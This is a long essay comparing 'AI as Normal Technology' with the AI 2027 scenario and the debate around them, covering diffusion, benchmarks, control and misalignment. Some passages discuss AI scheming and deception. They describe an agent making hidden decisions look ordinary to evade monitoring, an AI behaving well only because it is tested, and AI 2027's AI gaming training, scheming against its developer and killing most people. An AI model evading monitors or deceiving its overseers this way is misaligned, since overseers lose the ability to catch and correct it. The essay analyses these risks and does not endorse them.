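Narayanan and Kapoor begin with tasks where mistakes can do serious harm. With colleagues, they had earlier listed about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", in which an institution uses machine learning to predict what a person will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Most of these systems applied regression, a decades-old statistical technique, to a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the design behind modern language models. They conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades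 behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives as its main example of the danger a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital records software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so in old records the tool could "predict" the disease from its treatment. It had no such clue for patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis, and those were the patients for whom a warning would have been useful.

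This is a good reason for hospitals to be careful, but it is poor evidence that they are careful. Hospitals had adopted the tool before outside researchers found out how badly it worked, and the title of the study that exposed the problem describes the tool as "widely implemented".

The essay relies on a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming for its evidence on ordinary work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The economists put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate in effect assumes that AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it.

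Narayanan and Kapoor treat these figures as small. The lower figure is small, since American labour productivity grew that much about every five weeks between 2005 and 2016. But the upper figure equals eight months of growth at that rate, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The range is too wide to support a firm conclusion about speed.

The same survey found that generative AI had reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that their buyers may have used them for many more hours. They make a similar objection in the *Guide* to the figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months. They argue that it includes people who tried a free product out of curiosity, and that two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work around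 ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

"AI as Normal Technology" also offers a plausible explanation of why AI seems to spread faster than it does. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford it, and learned about it gradually at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to.

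### Do prediction tools tell us about chatbots?

The 50 prediction systems differ from chatbots in ways that matter for the argument. A court or an insurer has to choose such a system deliberately, and the people assessed with it may appeal or sue, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser without asking anyone. The systems may also lack transformers for a reason other than safety. If regression predicts people's behaviour about as well as newer methods, an agency has no reason to replace it.

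Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a very different pattern for AI agents. By early 2026 people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments, and many of the tools supported finance and business. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that downloading a tool is not the same as relying on it, but many people evidently did not wait for the kind of review that a hospital or a court would carry out.

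Medicine is a useful intermediate case, because doctors can use a chatbot privately but remain responsible for their patients. An American Medical Association survey cited in the *Guide* found that most doctors were using AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. So the lesson from prediction tools seems to carry over to decisions for which someone is clearly accountable. It is a poor guide to other office work, for which the hours people spend using AI are better evidence.

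### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer perform a new task. To filter spam before machine learning, programmers had to write the rules. With machine learning, they only had to collect examples, and with a language model, they may only have to describe the task in English.

Even at the top rung, people may still have to build applications, because a system there won't necessarily do everything immediately. Some fields do require little of this work. A language model makes a translation program fairly easy to build, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human from little more than the rules, by playing against itself for a few hours.

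Self-driving cars improved through a loop similar to AlphaZero's, as better driving let engineers collect better data. But each round was slower because mistakes on real roads could hurt people, whereas AlphaZero could safely lose a million games. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable tasks to be more like driving. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace, and privacy rules limit how much of that learning companies can pool. Drug tests and economic experiments involve people, and societies won't let developers run as many as they like.

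"AI as Normal Technology" also describes a gap between capability and reliability. Suppose an agent that books travel completes each step correctly 95% of the time. If a trip takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the agent succeeds only 36% of the time. It can do every step but isn't yet reliable enough to book trips unsupervised. Raising the success rate per step to 99.5% raises the rate for the whole trip to 90%. A seemingly small technical advance can therefore make a useless agent suddenly useful, which is harder to reconcile with the essay's expectation of gradual change.

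The essay's doubts about invention have held up least well. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the transformer had dominated AI for most of a decade. They also cited a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in larger fields, and suggested that AI research might be stuck for this reason. In November 2026, however, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. The essay's main argument survives this change, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said from the start that it would hold however fast AI methods improved.

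### Why benchmarks mislead

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows very little about whether it can do a lawyer's job. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and a lawyer's work doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

"AI as Normal Technology" questions the construct validity of AI benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what people take them to measure. It also argues that the easiest tasks to test are often the least important. For example, it is easy to check whether a program has sorted legal requests into the right categories, because each request has a correct category. An AI's attempt to argue a case is harder to grade because lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to argue it, yet automating that work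 would change the profession far more.

Forecasts can have the same flaw. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance that machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so a confident answer implies little about jobs.

This argument limits what we can conclude from a high score, but it doesn't show that AI is bad at the untested work. Lawyers can plan a case, for example, even though that ability is just as hard to grade. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps professionals at work. Those available in early 2025 usually found modest benefits, but substantial job losses in a few occupations such as copywriting and translation. These results describe the products of that time, and new products can make them outdated almost as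 quickly as new models do with benchmarks.

### Power instead of intelligence

Part II of the essay begins with a familiar diagram that places a mouse, a chimpanzee and a human on a scale of intelligence, with AI far beyond them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale because they think intelligence is too ill-defined to measure on one line. They think the important quality is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In a sense, they are already "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors.

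Narayanan and Kapoor separate the risk that greater capability will give AI systems more power from the risk that powerful systems will escape human control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence often think the first is hard to prevent, so they work on alignment, which tries to ensure that even a very powerful AI has goals that match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Eighteen months later, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) took its title from the same distinction between capability and power.

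Narayanan explained his optimism on a *New York Times* podcast quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). He said power depends on the environment as well as the AI, and "that environment is something that we control". This is true of a bank that decides which accounts an agent can access, but less obviously true of the internet, which nobody controls as a whole and where an agent can look for the system with the weakest protection. The essay defines power as the ability to change one's environment. A sufficiently capable agent could use a small amount of access to gain more, so the two steps may be hard to separate.

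Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use it. They concede that in chess a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves, but they think chess is unusual because it rewards enormous amounts of fast calculation. When a real-world task such as controlling a nuclear reactor needs superhuman speed, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

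People with AI are the right comparison when asking what humanity can achieve. But a person who knows when to defer to an AI will always do at least as well with it as the AI does alone, so the result is almost guaranteed and doesn't show that the person contributes anything. A hospital has a reason to keep a doctor who improves an AI's diagnoses, but it could save money by dropping one who only approves them.

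### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The forecasting prediction relies on the idea of irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance and that no amount of skill can remove. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the real chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

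*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while one who says 60% scores 0.22, which is barely worse. If trained people are usually about that close to the truth, no AI can beat them by as much as computers beat people at chess.

Even if AI never meaningfully outperforms people on a Brier score, a small advantage could still win it a great deal of money from them. If a bet that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 60 cents because most people put the chance at 60%, someone who knows the chance is 70% will make an average profit of about 17%.

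In the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that irreducible error is not fixed, because better polls allow better forecasts. They add that advances in AI can improve human forecasters too. This is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to judge, since the judgment depends on when a "simple" tool becomes an AI that does the forecasting itself. In the original essay, they admitted that making both predictions precise would take some care, for instance in deciding how much to allow for people's limited patience.

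The persuasion prediction is about self-interest because subjects in many experiments lose nothing by being persuaded. In one evaluation of language models, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither result shows that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. But it is unclear whether a successful fraud would count as persuading people to act against their self-interest, because it deceives them about what their interests are.

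### When work becomes supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as AI does more of the work and people remain in control, a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They compare this with factories, where people once did the manual work and now monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns.

Jobs also involve more than their most visible task. The sociologist Karen Levy points out that truck drivers inspect and repair their vehicles, secure freight, keep food cold and deal with customers. In his slides, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades, though apparently not because radiologists are known to do anything better than AI. Narayanan takes this as a hint that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

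People can oversee an AI without approving everything it does. Suppose an AI settles 1,000 insurance claims a day and a reviewer can check 50. Checking them all would take 20 reviewers, who might soon approve claims without reading them. Instead, a monitoring program could send the 50 most unusual decisions to one reviewer. The insurer could also make payments reversible for a week, stop the system automatically if total payments exceed a limit, and restrict its access to the records it needs. Most of these methods come from older fields such as cybersecurity and industrial safety engineering.

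This is the most practical part of the essay, and it shows that control can be partial. But the monitoring works only if bad decisions look unusual. Honest mistakes often do, but an agent trying to hide a decision would try to make it look ordinary.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do the most to keep people in charge of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. But they also say that a company that has a person approve every action may lose to competitors with a less safe method. Both can happen, because a company will pay for control that prevents its own losses but has much less reason to pay for control that protects strangers. By September 2026, they had conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

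### Arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor explain arms races by the same gap between private and public costs. American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers bore much of the harm. Regulation ended these races by making companies pay for it. In self-driving cars, the market also helped. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and then much of its business. Uber, notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

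Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media developed differently than cars did. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to society. Neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on social media companies, even though the harm may be large. They think that some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media, so governments should collect evidence early.

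Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries, since accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not to build unsafe nuclear power stations. This comparison depends on excluding military AI, which they do explicitly, because much of it is classified and they think it needs deeper analysis. The exclusion leaves a large gap in their argument. Armies have no customers to lose, few outside regulators and a strong fear of falling behind, and the people their weapons harm are often in another country. The essay's reasons for optimism about companies mostly don't apply to armies.

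On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model only for a persuasive email, as an honest marketer would. The criminal intent lies in how the attacker combines the email with other steps. They therefore want most defences to be at later stages of an attack, where email filters, browsers and trained employees can stop it whoever wrote the message. Defenders can also use AI. Google, for instance, added language models to tools that search open-source software for flaws.

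Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. By contrast, more research is unlikely to resolve most of the uncertainty about nuclear war. The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but calling a risk speculative doesn't make it small, and a 2% chance of impact was enough for astronomers to keep tracking YR4.

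Narayanan and Kapoor base their central argument about misalignment on how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power without first testing it on lesser tasks. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, it would be sent back for repair the same day.

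Gradual adoption protects against an AI that is too literal-minded to behave well in tests, but not against one that behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem and say that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI to look for deception, and protect the systems it might attack. Those are real advantages, but if an AI is deceptive, passing smaller tests no longer shows that it is safe to give it larger responsibilities, so gradual adoption loses much of its protective value. *AI is Not Normal Technology* takes the opposite view of the engineering and calls technical progress on alignment urgent.

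### Resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, the most important risks are inequality, surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power, since people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests. Policies against superintelligence could worsen these risks by giving a few companies and governments control of AI.

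Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think policymakers can decide how to respond to the risk of an AI catastrophe by estimating its probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there is no useful reference class for an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Yet their own forecast of slow diffusion relies on a reference class of electricity, computers and the internet. They could answer that these technologies actually spread, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened. That difference is fair, but it is still disputed whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity.

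"AI as Normal Technology" argues instead for resilience, the ability of a society to suffer a shock and keep working. Its proposals include protecting whistleblowers, reporting accidents, hiring technical experts in government and supporting a free press, which would help under almost any view of AI. The paper opposes "nonproliferation", which would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. It argues that such limits are unenforceable because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. It also argues that they would make many products depend on the same few models, so that a single flaw could affect them all, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

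"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends releasing open models and spreading responsibility among several regulators, while admitting that these steps might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This is awkward because the paper asks policymakers to prefer measures that do no harm if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. Its solution is to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That may work for regulators, who can share their powers and later take them back, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

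Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience allows for regulation, and they think good rules can even speed up AI's use. For example, an American law of 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online contracts. Small drones also spread rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, liked the approach but thought they relied too heavily on resilience. He wanted them to confront the companies and investors who profit from AI, because he thought these groups would make it hard to use AI for anything that didn't increase their power.

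### Does slow diffusion keep AI under control?

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain links increases in AI's capability to its effects on society. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so people can intervene at many points along the chain. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that is where they should be. Even if an AI improved its own design, that would not change a hospital's rules or give the AI a bank's permission to move money.

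*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that its arguments about the economy and safety are largely separate. Slow diffusion helps with safety when the danger grows with use. If AI tutors turn out to harm children's education, it is much better to discover this when 2% of schools have them than when 90% do.

Other dangers depend on what a single system can do. An AI that no company has adopted adds nothing to productivity, but if it runs on its developer's computers with an internet connection, it could still break into a power company. A dangerous pathogen likewise needs to leave only one laboratory. Much of the argument therefore depends on the claim that risks arise mainly from deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan later revised this claim, among others, writing in 2026 that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation.

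If very capable AI helps to deploy itself, as Sarma and colleagues suggest it might, limits outside the system may also weaken. Some barriers would surely remain, including laws that require a person's consent, but others exist only because people have always taken a long time to adapt software and procedures.

### What would count against it

Some readers became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5, but the two replied that these readers had misunderstood it. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would show whether they were right. They also call the thesis "almost tautological" because it seems obvious to people who already share their view of how technology affects society.

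That would make it impossible to refute if the causal chain were all there was to it. Every technology has to be used before it changes much. But the essay also contains claims that could turn out to be false:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI's economic effects take decades | AI takes over most of the work in several major industries within a few years |
| Diffusion is slow where mistakes are costly | Hospitals or courts quickly hand important decisions to AI |
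| AI can't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion | It clearly does so in a fair contest |
| Control needs no scientific breakthrough | Developers apply the known methods properly and still lose control |

Most of these tests are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that in 2027 the world will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but many people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect little visible change until shortly before it happens. Ordinary growth in the meantime is therefore weak evidence for either view. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* likewise describes one side as expecting gradual improvement and the other as expecting a sharp acceleration once AI automates AI research.

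Ohm thinks the word "normal" puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. That is a sensible place to start, but a burden of proof only determines what to believe before there is evidence, and it doesn't justify discounting evidence that arrives later.

In a footnote to the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan calls the framework correct "unless and until" some such discontinuity makes future effects very different from past ones. The framework could therefore survive any amount of gradual change and then fail suddenly, with little warning from the adoption figures, so someone who relies on it needs to watch AI research as well as the economy. Kapoor and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in November 2026,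 when they founded a research organisation whose first listed question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

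## 2025: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology as rival views

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every kind of thinking within three years, came out on 3 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay followed twelve days later. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the timing was a coincidence, because the Knight Institute had chosen the essay's publication date to fit a symposium. Journalists soon paired the two texts. *The New Yorker* contrasted them, and the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein presented them as two visions of the coming years. In October 2026 The Ezra Klein Show still introduced the national debate as a choice between AI as an "alien mind" and AI as something more normal.

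The pairing was convenient because writers on AI are divided over how fast its effects will come and whether it is a tool or an agent, and each text takes a position on both. *AI 2027* treats AI as an agent whose effects will come within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* treats it as a tool whose effects will come over decades.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027. The scenario follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research to stay ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as people alone would in a week and a half.

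| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help researchers write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do any coding task in AI research as well as the best human coder, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Run most of the research, with a few people advising | 10 |
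| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | 50 |

By November the AI is vastly better at research than the best human researcher, and by December it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

The scenario in *AI 2027* includes bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Progress is only four times as fast, because choosing good experiments remains hard and the experiments need computing power. In June algorithms improve ten times as fast, but computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress, grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about five times as fast.

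AI 2027 bases the date of its first big step on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The length of the coding tasks that AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If AI could do hour-long tasks in April 2025 and the length kept doubling every four months, it could do tasks of about 54 hours by March 2027, little more than a working week. In the scenario, AI does tasks that would take a skilled person years, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

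For the later steps, AI 2027 estimates how long people alone would need and then adjusts for the help of AI. If people would need four years for a step and AI makes progress eight times as fast, the step takes six months. Both numbers are hard to know in advance. Faster research also does not guarantee a large improvement, because the easy gains may run out. In one of its examples, people would reach the limits of a line of research after five to ten years. If AI made progress 100 times as fast, it would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days and then stall. An intelligence explosion therefore requires many undiscovered improvements, as well as researchers who find them quickly.

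The scenario's AI learns to do whatever scores well in training, which differs from what OpenBrain wanted. By September it is willing to scheme against the company. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills most people with a biological weapon in the mid-2030s. In the other, developers slow down and humanity survives.

The year 2027 was the single most likely one in the authors' forecasts, but they thought it more likely than not that the decisive advances would come later. Many readers nevertheless took it as a firm prediction. At publication, the median date for AI at least as able as top humans was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033, though the group sharply shortened its timelines a year later.

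### Alexander's reply

That summer the blogger Scott Alexander, who had turned the AI 2027 scenario into readable prose, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. His most persuasive argument was about how people adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor had found that courts, insurers and hospitals rarely used modern AI to predict what people would do. Alexander thinks these uses belong to the 2010s. A hospital that wanted a tool for predicting sepsis had to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan just by typing it in. Alexander, a doctor, says he and his colleagues do this regularly. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals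 using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's finding that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The surveys may have reached different doctors or asked different questions. Neither figure measures how many decisions AI changed. But Alexander's explanation doesn't depend on the exact figure. People can now use a powerful technology at work without their employer's approval, which was never true of factory electrification.

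He also argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an update. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

The boldest adopters are a strong reason to think that AI's dangers may come early, but a weaker reason to think that productivity will rise early. If one hospital in a hundred lets AI make its diagnoses, its patients are at risk at once, but national productivity hardly changes because it also depends on the other ninety-nine. Those hospitals may follow if the first does well, but that takes time.

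The argument about AI companies is stronger still. The AI 2027 scenario depends mainly on the use of AI by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can use them before anyone else, so slow adoption in places like hospitals doesn't delay them. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about diffusion therefore has little bearing on whether AI can speed up AI research, the step on which the rest of the scenario depends.

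Alexander's third point concerns self-driving cars, which Narayanan and Kapoor had used to show how slowly AI learns when mistakes are dangerous. Alexander replies that teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken two decades because that generation of AI needed so much data, and later AI may need less.

This shows that AI's need for data is not fixed, although the comparison leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has spent learning how objects move and how people behave. Learning from less data reduces the number of trials needed but doesn't make each one shorter. If an AI can choose a drug after two trials instead of twenty, that is a large saving, but each trial still takes as long as the patients take to respond.

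The AI Futures Project also objects to giving a danger less weight because it is "speculative", the word Narayanan and Kapoor use for catastrophic misalignment. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections, while "base-raters" observed that the world seldom changes very quickly. The base-raters were wrong about the coronavirus, but they have been right in other cases, and Alexander mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. He argues only that being very uncertain about a danger is not a reason to act as if it were absent.

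On control, Alexander compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A company's security staff can assume that their spam filter isn't plotting against them, but an intelligence agency can't assume this about its employees, so it checks their loyalty as well as locking its doors. Alexander thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control would work for a while, but that a highly capable AI would be more like a spy than a spam filter. He still calls Narayanan and Kapoor roughly "75% allies".

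### Bottlenecks outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought the two sides would only talk past each other. They gave the example of forecasting, where Alexander had argued that there was no particular reason to expect evolution to have made people capable of the best possible contest score. But Narayanan and Kapoor had never claimed that biology set the limit, since they count the tools people use as part of human ability.

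They mainly answered that self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks outside an AI system. The *Guide* points to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Better software can't reform the institutions responsible. Earlier technology has also sped up many of the steps that AI is good at, so the remaining slow steps tend to be those held back by regulation or other outside constraints.

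This argument is convincing about airports but much less so about OpenBrain. For most of the scenario, the important events happen on one company's computers, where the main limits are computing power and the time experiments take. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that those limits are also outside the AI's design, but *AI 2027* already allows for them, so the disagreement there is about how much they slow research.

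Kokotajlo's record gives some support to both sides. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a forecast that anticipated models that reason step by step, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a point he conceded. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, but it is a reason to take the scenario's account of AI research more seriously than its account of how governments and the public will react.

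Narayanan and Kapoor expect that any error of theirs would be "wholesale" rather than slight. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it.

### What the two sides agreed

In July 2025 members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised not to find one. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was there, then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

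The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. When it takes over one task, people move to others, and the remaining tasks limit the gains. Both sides also agree that strong AGI will not be normal if developers build and deploy it within the next decade. An AI that adapts at least as well as people could also take over the tasks they would have moved to.

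After the statement, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" disagreed mainly about when strong AGI will arrive and how anyone could build it, though they had earlier seemed to disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon; people will be better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
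| Can a laboratory build it? | Yes, largely by automating AI research | No; AI will have to learn from use in the real world |
| What would self-improvement lead to? | A rapid explosion of abilities | Limits such as a lack of real-world data |
| Can people control it without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other methods of control will help |

Narayanan and Kapoor see AGI as a property of an AI system and its surroundings together. A model trained thoroughly in the law, for instance, might still have to be used in a law firm to learn what the firm's clients want. If strong AGI requires experience from thousands of workplaces, slow adoption will delay its invention.

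In April they had said that AI's effects would be slow however fast its methods improved, because people would need time to adopt it. By November they were also saying that AI could not become generally capable until people had used it widely. The new claim depends on how much experience AI needs, which Alexander refuses to treat as fixed. An AI that could learn a job from ten examples might get them from its developer's own staff.

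The agreement about what follows strong AGI concedes less than it seems to. Like Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker, strong AGI can by definition adapt to new situations, so it would overcome much of what slows ordinary technology. The agreement also covers only AI that has been built and deployed, whereas the most dangerous model in *AI 2027* never goes on sale. The Asterisk article covers that case separately, and both sides say that a rapid, secret increase in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

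The two sides also agree on a good deal of policy. They regard alignment as unsolved, want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and oppose giving current AI control of critical systems. They support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about its risks by using it.

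Both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Because the two sides agreed on so much about the near future, events before 2029 could do little to show who was right, unless those events contradicted both.

### Objections to the choice itself

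Some critics thought both texts addressed the wrong question. The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) that the debate "centers on speed and shoggoths". In a story by H. P. Lovecraft, shoggoths are shapeless servants that rebel against their masters, so the phrase matches the questions of how fast AI will act and whether it will have aims of its own.

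Farrell compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. When a bad harvest raises the price of wheat, for example, a baker uses less flour, even if the baker has never heard of the harvest. The price reduces what thousands of people know to a number that others can act on. A bureaucracy does something similar with its categories and forms. In Farrell's account, a language model does this with written culture, condensing an enormous body of text into something people can query. Such systems can be very useful while remaining indifferent to the people they harm.

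Farrell borrows from the statistician Cosma Shalizi the idea that the Industrial Revolution was the "Singularity", the sudden break in history that some writers expect from AI. Farrell thinks it is still going on, and that electricity, computers and AI are successive parts of it. He says explicitly that this view is not a midpoint between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe reorganisation mostly as something that takes time. Farrell usefully adds to the history of electricity by pointing out that reorganisation is also a struggle over which changes should happen and who will benefit. Hospital staff may be slow to adopt a new system because they haven't learned it, or because they have and don't like what it would do to their jobs. Training would help only with the first problem. Farrell's approach is much less useful for predicting how fast AI will change anything,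 and he admits that the social sciences are not yet ready to study it properly.

Ethan Zuckerman, who writes about technology, accepted the essay's economic argument but disliked the word "normal". In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), he notes that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. That fits the normal-technology view. But for about a day in May 2025, Grok answered questions on many subjects with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, probably because someone had changed the hidden instructions that accompany every question.

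Zuckerman writes that for forty years, when a program misbehaved, he could assume he had made a mistake that he could find. Developers of language models instead write long lists of instructions, hoping to prevent behaviour they can't fully explain. Asking whether AI is a tool or an agent leaves out this problem. Grok had no plan of its own that day, but it differed from an electric motor because nobody could have worked out from its design what it would say next. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss unreliable AI, but the comparison with electricity makes that part of their essay easy to forget.

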